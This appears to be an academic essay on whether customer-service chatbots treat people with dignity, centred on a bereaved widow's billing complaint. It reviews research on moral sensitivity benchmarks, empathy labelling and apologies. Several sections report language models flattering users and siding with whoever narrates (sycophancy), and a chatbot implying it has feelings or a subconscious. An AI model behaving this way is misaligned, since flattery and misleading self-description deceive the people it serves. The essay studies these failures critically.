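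The goodwill gesture is the hardest line to assess because the widow might well feel grateful and valued. The three duties come largely from psychological needs, and a company can meet those needs while denying a customer's claim. Alberts and colleagues object to misleading people, which would cover some of these cases. But someone has to know what the widow was owed to see that the gesture misleads her, and Darwall's and Feinberg's accounts of claims explain that better than a theory of needs does.

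### Respect from the people behind the machine

Seymour and colleagues point out that how one judges a system depends on where one draws its boundary. Someone who looks only at the chat window may find the better reply respectful, but if she includes the post room, she may find that the company sent the widow another demand for payment the same day.

Babushkina (2022), in *What does it mean for a robot to be respectful?*, argues that a robot cannot respect anyone, but that it can be respectful if and only if its dealings with people reflect the respectful attitude of the humans who design and operate it. Principles that express those humans' respect for persons must govern what the robot does. She defines respect for persons as a commitment to the values that make someone a person, including intellect, autonomy, personal integrity and reasonable emotional reactions to others.

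Suppose two telephone companies use the same language model with the same instructions and send the widow the same reply. The first company wrote the instructions after asking bereaved customers what had hurt them, while the second copied them because complaints are expensive. On Babushkina's account, only the first company's agent is respectful, although the widow can't tell the two apart. People judge presents and compliments in much the same way.

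Alberts and colleagues think the account suits older robots, whose behaviour was specified by their designers. Designers can't fully control what a language model writes, and customers may feel disrespected when nobody meant any disrespect. The point about control isn't decisive, because people also show their attitudes in how they handle something they can't fully control. A company shows little regard for bereaved people if it gives them an unpredictable system to talk to without testing it first.

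The point about unintended offence is stronger, since a kind and conscientious team can still build a clumsy chatbot. Babushkina doesn't have to call that chatbot respectful, because she requires suitable conduct as well as a suitable attitude. But if the chatbot keeps asking the widow when her husband died, the widow has a complaint regardless of how the team felt about her.

### Whether a company can apologise through a chatbot

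A company can apologise in a printed letter even though the printer isn't sorry. Magnus and colleagues deny that a chatbot can apologise. Their reasons count against an apology on the chatbot's own behalf, but they don't show that the company can't apologise through it. The company is responsible for the fee, and a chatbot that writes "we" might deliver the company's apology in the same way as a letter.

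Somebody at a company usually approves the wording of a letter and decides to send it, but a language model composes its reply in seconds, and perhaps no employee ever reads it. For the model's apology to be the company's own, the company must have done more in advance than it would for a letter.

Someone with the authority to speak for the organisation must have decided that it will admit errors of this kind. The agent must also have grounds for the admission. *AI Apology* (2024), a review by Harland and colleagues, explains that a system must detect an offence and recognise its own part in causing it before it can compose an apology. For the late fee, the dates in the record provide most of the evidence needed.

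The company must then stand by what the agent wrote, whether or not the law would hold it to those words. If a manager later tells the widow that the chatbot had no authority to admit anything, she will reasonably conclude that the company never apologised. The company must also act on the admission by repairing the billing software and making sure that someone on its staff learns what happened to her.

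A model may also write things that nobody authorised. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* discusses responsibility gaps, in which nobody is responsible for an event because no human controlled it or could have predicted it. These differ from cases where someone is responsible but we don't know who. For example, a company's chatbot might apologise for a rude telephone call that never took place. Limiting apologies to errors in the record would make this less likely, and the company could fill the gap by agreeing beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the chatbot writes.

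All this assumes that a company can apologise. LeBar (2019) considers Mitsubishi's apology to Murphy, one of thousands of Allied prisoners of war whom the company had wronged. Murphy and the executives both treated the matter as a grave moral wrong by Mitsubishi, which suggests that a company can be a moral agent, but LeBar argues that the case also gives grounds for doubting this. If the doubts are right, any regret has to belong to particular people, and the victim of a wrong as serious as Mitsubishi's could fairly expect to hear it from them. For a much smaller wrong, such as a late fee, a written admission might be enough.

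### Whether good conduct is only a way of managing customers

A company might meet all three duties because customers who feel respected complain less and stay longer. Its respect would then be like a boxer's respect for his opponent's left jab, which he takes into account in order to win. The objection is more pressing because, according to the psychology behind the duties, people become more willing to cooperate when others support their needs. A department whose job is to stop customers leaving could use the same research to persuade them to stay.

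Alberts and colleagues would reject that use of it. The psychological theory arose partly in opposition to attempts to control people through rewards and punishments, and they object to treating a person as "a thing to be steered". They also warn against chatbots that act like friends, and sometimes prefer ordinary menus and buttons, which people can use without dealing with the apparent feelings of another social actor.

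An agent's conduct can also show whether it is respecting a customer or just managing her, though one conversation is rarely enough to tell. Suppose the account history shows that the company overcharged the widow's husband for two years, and she doesn't know. An agent built only to keep her content has no reason to mention it, while a respectful one would tell her and refund the money. So a company that wants to know which kind it has should look at cases where decent treatment is against the company's interests and the customer would never have complained.

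Even this check can't establish anyone's motives. A company might disclose the overcharge only because it fears a regulator. Its agent would then pass a test of conduct but fail Babushkina's test. The widow would get her money whatever the company's motive, but she might be right to think that nobody there cared whether she got it.

### Whether "I'm sorry" deceives people

A chatbot that writes "I'm sorry" seems to report a feeling that it may not have. Magnus and colleagues describe a 2024 exchange in which a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon in a story was a man. Gemini apologised and called this "a subconscious bias on my part", which implied that it had a subconscious. Companies have some incentive to allow such language, since *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) reports research in which people rated a system as more likeable when its apology took full blame and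 conveyed empathy.

One reply is that adults aren't fooled, because they know what a chatbot is. Laitinen and colleagues partly agree. They discuss Alice, a robot in the form of a girl that asks old people for small favours, such as opening a window, so that they can feel useful. They wonder in what sense this helps anyone, but they think deceptive attachment is a greater danger for children and people with dementia than for healthy adults who understand what they are dealing with. Magnus and colleagues are more cautious, since people may respond socially to a chatbot even when they know what it is. The widow, for example, understands what a chatbot is, but she may not be thinking about that when she is holding a debt-collection letter at midnight.

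Another reply is that polite formulas deceive no one, since callers don't imagine that a recorded voice regrets keeping them on hold. But callers recognise the recorded apology as a formula because everybody hears the same one. A language model fits its words to the customer's own loss, so they look much more like something a person meant.

A company can avoid most of the problem by wording its chatbot's messages carefully. "I'm heartbroken for you" claims a feeling that the chatbot may not have, so the company could use "We should not have charged this fee" instead. "We are sorry" falls between the two, and is honest if people at the company do regret what happened. Some designers would go further and stop chatbots from using the first person at all. Magnus and colleagues don't insist on this, but they want chatbots to make clear that they are chatbots.

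They also offer a way to judge an apology's honesty that doesn't depend on feeling. An apology reflects a moral record of what happened and who was in the wrong, and that record can be accurate or inaccurate even though the apology itself isn't strictly true or false. They suggest that people might call an apology "bullshit" if whoever makes it is indifferent to this record, extending the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard for the truth. An automated apology is not indifferent in this way if it depends on the dates in the account and the company will stand by it.

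### What carries over from automated therapy

Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren (2026), in *Is Automated Therapy Dignified?*, consider therapy, where the relationship matters much more. They use the philosopher Suzy Killmister's account, which distinguishes three strands of dignity. People have personal dignity when they live up to norms they set for themselves, and social dignity when they live up to those of their community. They have status dignity when they belong to a group whose members are owed respectful treatment, such as patients.

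Automated therapy can help or harm each of these. Someone who is ashamed to tell another person about an illness may keep his personal dignity by telling a machine, provided the information stays private. Often it does not. In a study they cite of 578 mental health apps, 44% shared personal health information with third parties. Leaving a suffering person on a waiting list is disrespectful, so quicker access through a machine supports his dignity as a patient. But offering him only a machine when he is desperate may also be disrespectful. They conclude that replacing therapists with machines may harm patients' dignity in a way that using machines alongside therapists need not.

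They also compare the machine with a therapist who seems caring but makes fun of his clients after the session. They argue that a machine without empathy merely fails to give respect, whereas the therapist actively disrespects his clients. His fake care is therefore arguably worse than the machine's.

Much of this applies to customer service. A man who has lost his job may find it easier to tell a chatbot that he can't pay his bill, if the company protects what he writes. A representative who mutes the call to laugh at him treats him worse than a chatbot could. A company that adds an automated agent but keeps its representatives avoids the strongest objection to replacing them.

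The two cases differ, so the comparison fails. Some research suggests that the bond between therapist and patient affects how well treatment works, but a customer doesn't need a bond with a telephone company to get a fee cancelled. The widow is also writing to the company that wronged her, whereas a patient doesn't usually see a therapist because the therapist has wronged her. A chatbot's lack of empathy therefore does the widow less harm than it would do a patient, but she has more reason to ask whether anyone at the company has read her complaint.

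## Tests of whether language models recognise what a situation calls for

A company can check whether a language model recognises that the widow's husband has died, and what it then writes to her, without deciding whether the model respects her. Most researchers who run such tests use short written dilemmas, called vignettes, rather than customers' accounts. The results depend a good deal on how clear-cut the vignette is and what the researchers ask the model to do with it.

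### The relevant fact among irrelevant ones

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that the usual vignettes spare the model the hardest part of the task, which is picking out the morally relevant details. The vignettes leave out irrelevant details, use loaded words such as "steal", and end with a question that makes the dilemma obvious. Nobody edits a customer's message this way, so the widow might mention the hold music, her sister's contract and the late fee in one paragraph, and her husband's account adds two years of payments and a handset upgrade.

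The researchers gave six models and a group of ordinary people the same vignettes. Each model and person had to list the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion, and name any further information that would help. Nearly 600 online raters in each of two experiments then compared the answers in pairs.

The first experiment used 12 vignettes from earlier research, including the well-known one about a man who can't afford the drug that would save his wife. No model did worse than the human participants on any of the five tasks. The second experiment used 12 new vignettes with the loaded language taken out and irrelevant details mixed in. In one of these, a volunteer for a cat rescue visits a family that wants to foster a cat. It is a warm day, a train goes past, and boxes cover the floor. The three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try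 to hug him, but nobody in the story says that they may need help. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to mention what he saw to anyone else.

The table shows roughly how often a rater would prefer the model's list of relevant features to the person's. The percentages follow from the study's coefficients, and 50% would be a tie.

| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes with irrelevant detail |
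|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 Chat | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighting the features in the new vignettes. But once a model had its list of features, it explained them and drew conclusions about as well as people did, and Gemini was better than people at naming missing information. The models were weak mainly at picking out what mattered, which is also the difficulty in the widow's case.

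The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. Even the worst performer would win about four comparisons in ten, and the comparison favoured the humans, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers for each vignette but used the first answer each model gave. The two experiments also had different vignettes, human writers and raters, so the buried facts may not explain the whole change. Professional philosophers did no better than anyone else in the second experiment, perhaps because training in ethics doesn't help much with this task or because lay raters can't tell when it has.

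### The same question for newer models

All six of those models are now out of date. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight more recent ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is largely the same research group, and its conclusions were much more optimistic than in the earlier study.

The new test had 1,000 vignettes and no human comparison. The researchers asked each model to list the relevant features of a vignette, then asked again after adding an emotional anecdote, some irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. They reasoned that morally irrelevant additions shouldn't change the list. A separate program converted the two lists into numbers that represent their meaning and scored their similarity, with 1 as the maximum.

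The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. For comparison, a model's lists for two unrelated vignettes scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The researchers also tested a tiny older model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which scored about that low in several conditions, so the measure can detect a failure.

It is much less clear that the measure would catch the failure that matters to the widow, because the score averages over everything on the list. Suppose a model makes nine sensible points about billing, privacy and fairness, but the clutter in the account causes it to leave out the tenth, that her husband is dead. The other nine still match, so the score barely changes. The number of features did change in most conditions, and Kilov and colleagues concede that some moral content may have changed too, in ways their measure was too coarse to detect.

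They also point out that a model that gave the same bland list for every vignette would look perfectly stable. Ruling that out requires the opposite test, which changes the situation but keeps the customer's words the same, as Martin's yacht example suggested. Neither study included this test.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, found more worrying results, though mostly in small models. They placed a short, irrelevant story, such as one about a foul smell, before a moral choice. Some of the choices were easy, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. In these easy cases, unpleasant stories cut the probability that Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, would choose the decent option by more than 30% on average, the figure given in the paper's abstract. The stories affected GPT-4.1 much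 less and made no significant difference to how it judged other people's conduct.

Shaw and colleagues left out stories about extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties. That was sensible for an experiment about irrelevant details, but a customer-service agent can't exclude them. If a customer mentions a funeral, the agent has to work out whether it is the reason she hasn't paid or whether she mentioned it in passing and only wants her router fixed.

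### What models list and what they volunteer

In all of these tests, somebody asks the model what matters morally. The widow will only mention a late fee, and the model will have to bring up the moral considerations without being asked.

Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) present *MoReBench* as a test of how language models reason about dilemmas, whereas older tests often looked only at outcomes. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote a checklist of points that a good analysis should cover, and an automated judge marks which of them a model's answer includes. Strong models typically cover 60% to 75% of the points.

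Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected that the models could do better than this, and asked them to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6's checklists covered 89.0% of what the philosophers had listed, compared with 70.9% for its ordinary answers. GPT-5.4 went from 68.2% to 88.0%. So models can apparently identify quite a few considerations that they leave out of their ordinary answers. A company might recover some of these by having its agent list what matters in a case before it writes to the customer, though Zhu and Lazar did not test this with customers.

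The models also raised points that the philosophers hadn't. Among the points that only one side made, respect for dignity came up 50 times in the models' lists and 4 times in the philosophers'. For humiliation or shame, the counts were 47 and 4. The ratios are large, but dignity accounts for less than 1% of the 5,748 points that appeared only in the pooled lists of the 11 models. Another language model labelled the points.

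There is also reason to doubt the more general result. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. This could mean that almost any language model can identify moral considerations as well as a philosopher, or that a long enough checklist will match almost anything. I'd guess both are partly true, but the second would make the test a poor guide to which model a company should use.

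Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific. After GPT-5.4 proposed more general wording and another model reviewed it, the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that badly written criteria had lowered the models' scores. That may be right, but general criteria are also easier to meet. Almost any polite reply would satisfy "Shows consideration for a bereaved customer", whereas the widow cares about a very specific criterion, "Doesn't ask for the date of death, because she has already given it".

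### Whether people rate a model's advice above an expert's

Other researchers don't use checklists and instead ask people whose moral advice they prefer. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without telling them which were which. The raters rated GPT-4's evaluations more highly, but the human ones were written by undergraduates.

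A harder test compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, while their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such results should be treated with skepticism.

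Lay raters may miss mistakes that an expert would catch. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) therefore included academics and clergy among its 187 raters, who compared Appiah's advice with GPT-4's on 20 dilemmas. The raters found the two about equally useful when they scored them separately, but picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time when they had to choose. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made these choices, which is too few to show a real preference. The ratings date from autumn 2023, so the model is older than the paper's date suggests.

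Another worry is that people are rating the prose rather than the moral reasoning. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, makes that case in its title. Meincke and colleagues tried to address this by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to copy. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means GPT-4 was partly imitating the expert it was compared with.

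These studies share a bigger limitation when applied to the widow's case. People who write to The Ethicist already know they have a moral problem and describe it as clearly as they can, so the adviser does not have to notice it.

### Moral competence and moral vocabulary

A model trained on many advice columns can sound wise without being reliable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains a distinction that Haas and colleagues drew in *Nature* that year between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. Tests that look only at the answers face what they call the facsimile problem, because a model may copy the form of moral reasoning with nothing stable behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another problem they raise, which is that moral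 judgement depends on many interacting considerations, including some that aren't moral.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) offers some evidence of the facsimile problem. It classified the moral language of 13 models by the stages of a theory of moral development in which people progress from self-interest through social rules to universal principles. Most adults don't reason at the highest stages, but the models used the language of those stages almost all the time, regardless of size or prompt. In some models, the chosen action didn't match the stated justification, so a model like that could explain what a company owes the bereaved and still leave the late fee in place.

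The paper suggests testing models on pairs of dilemmas in which the nobler-sounding answer is the wrong one. A customer-service version could compare two replies. In one, the company speaks of its deep commitment to treating every customer with dignity and asks for a death certificate it already has. In the other, it says "We've cancelled the fee, and you don't need to send anything." A model that prefers the first reply has learned little about respect beyond its vocabulary.

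Agreement with human judgements can also mislead. Researchers at Ohio State University compared two ChatGPT models' ratings of 60 situations with ratings from 940 people. The models' ratings rose and fell with people's, so the correlation was high, but they differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The newer model was GPT-4o, so the figures are out of date, but a high correlation can still hide such differences. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, likewise criticise evaluations for concentrating on whether models match human judgements.

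Semler's account of reasons-responsiveness suggests a better test: reversing the dates of the death and the late fee, especially if the customer's message stays just as sad. Passing many tests like this would be good evidence that the model will also treat other widows properly.

Passing these tests would not be evidence of regret or concern, since the psychopathic representative could pass them all too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, then current models don't have it. That conclusion rests on what the words mean and on views about what models are, so no benchmark score could overturn it.

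### Agreeing with customers who are wrong

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. *ELEPHANT* (2025) extends the idea using Goffman's notion of face, the image of themselves that people want to keep up in front of others. A model can protect a user's face by approving of what they did, or by avoiding any correction that might feel like an imposition. The paper calls this social sycophancy when it is excessive. The eight models tested were socially sycophantic far more often than people, and used indirect language 87% of the time.

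The benchmark includes posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies the benchmark to models at successive stages of training, using 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model then judged whether each tested model's reply validated the poster, avoided saying anything directly, or accepted the poster's version of events.

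The problem seems to persist in newer models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that recent models show almost no sycophancy on older tests. On ELEPHANT, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the poster's account in half of the forum cases under ordinary step-by-step prompting, and in none under a prompt the paper proposes. The sample was only ten prompts, far too few to show how common the problem is.

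A customer service agent that flatters customers can fail to take their claims seriously. Suppose a man disputes his roaming charges and insists that the company never warned him, but the record contains the warning and his reply to it. A sycophantic agent tells him that his frustration is completely valid and that the company should have been clearer. This soothes him, but taking his claim seriously would have meant checking whether it was true. An agent that agrees with everyone also makes its agreement worthless to the widow, whose complaint is justified, just as apologising to everyone who complains makes the apologies worthless.

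The benchmark can also test whether a model sides with whoever is talking. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) lists this as moral sycophancy, alongside validation, indirectness and framing. Researchers describe a quarrel from each side and count how often the model says the narrator is not at fault in both versions. A phone company would face this problem when a separated couple argued over a shared contract.

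A high rate of validation can be appropriate. The widow deserves to hear that she is right, and some people need a gentle answer. But the agreement should depend on the facts, which a company could check by sending its agent the same angry message with two different accounts behind it.

### Customers who write in a dialect

Suppose the widow writes, "He's three week dead and yous are still sending him bills." An agent might answer her less well than it would answer a customer who made the same complaint in standard English. It could misread her, explain things she already understands, or chummily imitate her way of speaking. Each of these replies might look harmless by itself, and the unfairness would appear only when someone compared it with the reply to the other customer.

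If dignity means equal standing, this comparison matters as much as any test of manners. The method for testing irrelevant details suits it well, because a customer's dialect shouldn't affect what the company owes her. Researchers could write the same complaint in several dialects and check whether the agent found the note about the death equally often, offered the same remedy, and explained no more than it needed to. Speakers of those dialects would have to judge the tone.

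None of the tests of moral recognition above did this. Kilov and colleagues' 1,000 vignettes were all in English, and the clutter they added was stories, details and old chats. Shaw and colleagues found that something irrelevant can change a model's judgement, which is a reason to test whether dialect can too, but their results don't show that it does.

Customer-service tests have a similar gap. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of a leading test, criticises the original for focusing on English. Other researchers had extended the original to five more languages, but mainly by machine translation, which made the conversations unnatural. Such a test would reveal little about how an agent treats someone who writes the way people in her town talk.

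### A customer-service test that a cruel agent could pass

*J-tau* adapts *τ-bench* (tau-bench), a benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) developed at the customer-service software company Sierra. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions about what the customer wants. The agent has to resolve the matter in conversation while obeying a policy, and has tools for looking up and changing records. The original tasks were about shops and airlines. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a later version that adds telephone support, where the customer also has tools and the agent may have to explain how to use them.

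According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds if the database ends up exactly as the correct sequence of actions would leave it, and if its messages contain the information the task requires. A program checks the messages by searching for particular strings of text, such as a price. *Counsel* (2026) calls this method outcome-centric. The method's advantages are that nobody has to argue about whether the customer got her refund, and that an agent can't get a good score through persuasive wording alone.

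In an invented task in the same style, a woman wants to return slippers she ordered for her husband, who has since died, and have £24.99 refunded to her card. The agent asks why she is returning them. She tells it, and it asks again. It remarks that customers often invent a death to get round the returns policy, and makes her confirm twice that he is "definitely deceased". Then it processes the return correctly and writes that she will receive £24.99.

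The agent gets full marks because the database is right and the message contains the price. Adding a courtesy instruction to the policy would not change this, because the scoring does not measure the agent's tone.

A considerate agent might even score worse. If it asks the simulated customer whether she would like to keep the slippers, and she decides that she would, the database no longer matches the correct answer and the agent fails. The method requires each task to have a single right outcome, so it can't easily accommodate a customer who changes her mind because the agent asked her a thoughtful question. An agent also gains nothing by noticing a need she hasn't mentioned, unless the task's writer built that need into the correct outcome.

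τ-bench does measure something the widow would care about, which is reliability. Yao and colleagues ran the same tasks repeatedly and counted how often an agent succeeded every time. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks eight times out of eight. Those scores are history, but the measure is still a good one. A company that answers thousands of bereaved customers needs an agent that gets it right every time, and an average can hide the people it failed. *J-tau* warns that some tasks in the benchmark are impossible or have more than one right answer, and that its way of combining scores flatters some models.

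Someone could add a second score for conduct, based on something like the three duties of Alberts and colleagues. It would measure whether the agent asked for facts it already had, explained what the customer already knew, or acted without her permission. A program could check the first against the record. Judging tone would be harder, and the simulated customer wouldn't be much help. *Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for real ones even for measuring task completion. They are probably less reliable still as stand-ins for a real customer whose husband has died.

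## Experiments on how people experience being answered by a machine

A benchmark can show whether an automated agent found the note about the husband's death, but not how the widow felt when she read its reply. Psychologists who study such reactions often ask people whether they felt heard. According to *Feeling heard*, people feel heard when they can say what they want to say and believe that the listener is attentive, empathic and respectful. The measure therefore includes respect only as the speaker perceives it.

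Attention alone isn't usually enough to make people feel heard. In the stories people told for *Feeling Heard: Experiences of Listening (or Not) at Work*, speakers felt unheard when a listener didn't follow through with action. The widow might feel the same if the company sent her a sensitive reply and then another bill. Most of the experiments on machines don't include any follow-up action. Participants describe or imagine something upsetting, read a few sentences in reply, and rate them.

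### The same words under two labels

A customer who dislikes an automated reply may dislike the words or the fact that a machine wrote them. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separated these two possibilities in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. Participants described a complicated situation in their lives and received a reply from a person or an AI system, labelled, correctly or incorrectly, as written by one or the other.

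People felt more heard by the AI system's replies than by the human ones, but less heard when they believed that a reply came from AI. A press release from USC (2024), the researchers' university, adds that the two effects roughly cancelled out. Participants therefore felt about equally heard by AI and humans when the labels were accurate, as Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) note in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) explains that the two effects don't contradict each other because one is a judgement about the reply and the other about its source.

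A good representative might have done better than the untrained human writers in that experiment, but expertise doesn't guarantee a high score on this measure. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study on verbal harassment, participants felt more heard after replies from language models than from human experts. They also reported lower well-being after the experts' replies than after those of ordinary people, perhaps because the experts sounded less supportive. A representative who goes straight to cancelling the fee might score lower for the same reason.

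The USC release also mentions that the AI system focused on emotional support and avoided overwhelming people with practical suggestions. Someone talking about a quarrel with her sister may want that. But the widow needs somebody to stop the debt collectors, and a reply that only validated her feelings would be strange coming from a telephone company.

In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote every reply, which isolated the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI. In the first study, participants wrote about a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. Some were led to believe it came from an AI system, and others that it came from another participant. Those who thought a person had written the reply found it more empathic.

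The gap, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group), was 0.34. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed a human wrote the reply would have given the higher rating about 60% of the time. The difference is real, but the two groups' ratings overlapped a lot.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study as a class project with a different language model and 272 participants, and found a similar effect (*d* = 0.47). The effect was larger than in the original, but the original had 725 participants, so the difference isn't a good reason to think that the penalty is growing.

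Involving a person doesn't necessarily remove the penalty. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared advice labelled as coming from a human, AI, or both. People rated the AI advice as less empathic than the human advice (*d* = 0.27), and the difference was almost the same for the joint advice (*d* = 0.26). They also rated both as less reliable than the human advice, but found all three equally easy to understand. A company that tells the widow "our team wrote this with the help of AI" may therefore seem no more empathic to her than one that says AI wrote the message alone.

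### What the label takes away

The label doesn't seem to affect all parts of empathy equally. Rubin and colleagues asked separately about understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring about the person. In Zhao's replication, people who believed a human had written the reply gave clearly higher ratings for sharing and caring. The gap for understanding was smaller and could have been due to chance. Rubin and colleagues likewise report that the penalty came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing and care, although Zhao notes that their first study did not show this pattern.

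This result matters for the widow because an admission mainly shows that the company has understood what happened, while in expressing sorrow the company claims to share a feeling. If the pattern carries over from empathy to complaints, an admission should lose less of its value when automated than condolences do. None of these experiments tested this, but a company could do so quite easily.

### Whom people choose to ask

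In most experiments, the researchers decide whether a human or an AI replies. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose. In three of their four studies, people imagined themselves in a series of situations and then picked a card from one of two decks, which were always accurately labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". In one situation, someone goes to tell their father how much they care about him and finds an ambulance outside because he has died in his sleep.

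Participants picked the human deck between 57% and 62% of the time, a consistent but not overwhelming preference. In two of the studies, about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. Yet when people chose AI, they rated its replies as more empathic and felt more heard. The first study combined these ratings into one score, which was 0.89 points higher for AI on a seven-point scale.

The size of that gap depended a good deal on which human replies were used for comparison. Student research assistants wrote the human replies in the first two studies. The third study used replies that earlier researchers had selected for their quality, some written by trained crisis responders, and the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. The gap was also small, at 0.26 points, in the fourth study, where participants described events from their own lives and received replies written for them. AI replies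 had no robust advantage over the high-quality human replies in how authentic they felt or how connected people felt to the writer.

Unlike the choices, the ratings leave out the moments when people least wanted a machine, because people rated an AI reply only after asking for one. If someone picks AI for a bad day at work and a human for her father's death, the ratings don't show how she would feel about a machine's reply to the death.

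The participants also thought that the AI system had put more effort into its replies. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may have answered as if the system were human, or may not have considered that the reply took it no effort. A long, careful paragraph is normally a sign of effort, and readers seem to give credit for it even when they know that nobody made any effort.

Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection, even when AI communicates in the same way* reports that participants in research by Rubin and colleagues were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot could have answered at once. They were waiting for empathy, though, and a customer facing debt collectors might prefer to have a chatbot cancel a fee today and hear from a person next week.

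### A note from a friend, a florist or ChatGPT

Dorigoni and Giardino (2025), in *The illusion of empathy*, also asked directly about respect. They told 120 people about Anna, who was in hospital either because she had just had her first baby or because she was dying. Her friend Roberta had sent flowers and a warm printed note. Participants rated the note, learned who had really written it, and rated it again. The table gives the average ratings out of 5, with 40 people in each row.

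| Who wrote the note | Authenticity, before and after | Respect, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Roberta | 3.83, then 4.35 | 4.42, then 4.22 |
| A florist, at Roberta's request | 3.80, then 2.15 | 4.35, then 3.60 |
| ChatGPT, at Roberta's request | 3.78, then 2.08 | 4.42, then 3.40 |

Dorigoni and Giardino emphasise that ChatGPT caused the steepest falls. But the florist did almost as badly, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant, though the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest difference. The results suggest that much of the damage came from learning that Roberta had not written her own note.

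A follow-up with 40 people had similar results, with respect ratings of 4.11 for the friend, 2.72 for the florist and 2.44 for AI. It deserves little weight because the paper describes the design in two incompatible ways. In one description everybody ranked all the sources, and in the other each person saw only one.

The widow isn't expecting a note from a friend. If she reaches a representative, he is a stranger the company pays to say suitable things on its behalf, so he is more like the florist than like Roberta. These results support the objection that a human voice adds little when the words are someone else's. They don't show what would happen if the representative wrote to her himself, without a script.

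### What people want from a chatbot's apology

*Who's Sorry Now* compared three kinds of apology. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an empathic one focused on the harm to the user, and an explanatory one described how the mistake happened. The 162 participants read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a user called Alice, and they repeatedly chose between two apologies. In one conversation, the chatbot got a booking time wrong, and in another it cited a nonexistent article. In the third, it suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who liked problem solving and teamwork, and she asked whether it would have suggested the same to a boy.

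People preferred the explanatory apology overall, and clearly preferred it for the booking. About half of those who chose it said they valued the explanation. For the sexist career advice, people preferred the empathic apology, because the explanatory one blamed the chatbot's training data and some saw this as an excuse. They had no clear favourite for the invented article.

A company replying to the widow could make the same mistake. "Our billing system doesn't read the notes on an account" is useful because it explains why her earlier call made no difference, but it sounds like an excuse unless the company adds that it should have built the system differently.

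The participants generally did not see chatbots as accountable. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average rating of 2.53 for how far chatbots control and are responsible for what they do. To explain their ratings, 39% said that a chatbot is only programmed code and cannot act, 31% held the people who make or use chatbots responsible, and 30% called a chatbot a machine without consciousness or feelings.

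Participants who credited chatbots with less of a mind were somewhat more likely to choose the empathic apology, although one might expect them to find a chatbot's sympathy worthless. The researchers suggest that signs of empathy may make up for the missing mind. The effect was weak and was one of many they tested, so it could be due to chance.

The study can't show how much the apologies were worth. Participants had to choose between two apologies and couldn't ask for none, though some complained that the messages were too long. The chatbot also corrected its mistake in every version, and Alice thanked it every time. The widow's case also differs because the chatbot apologised to Alice for its own error, whereas the widow was wronged by a company that had used other software.

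### When a machine is easier to face

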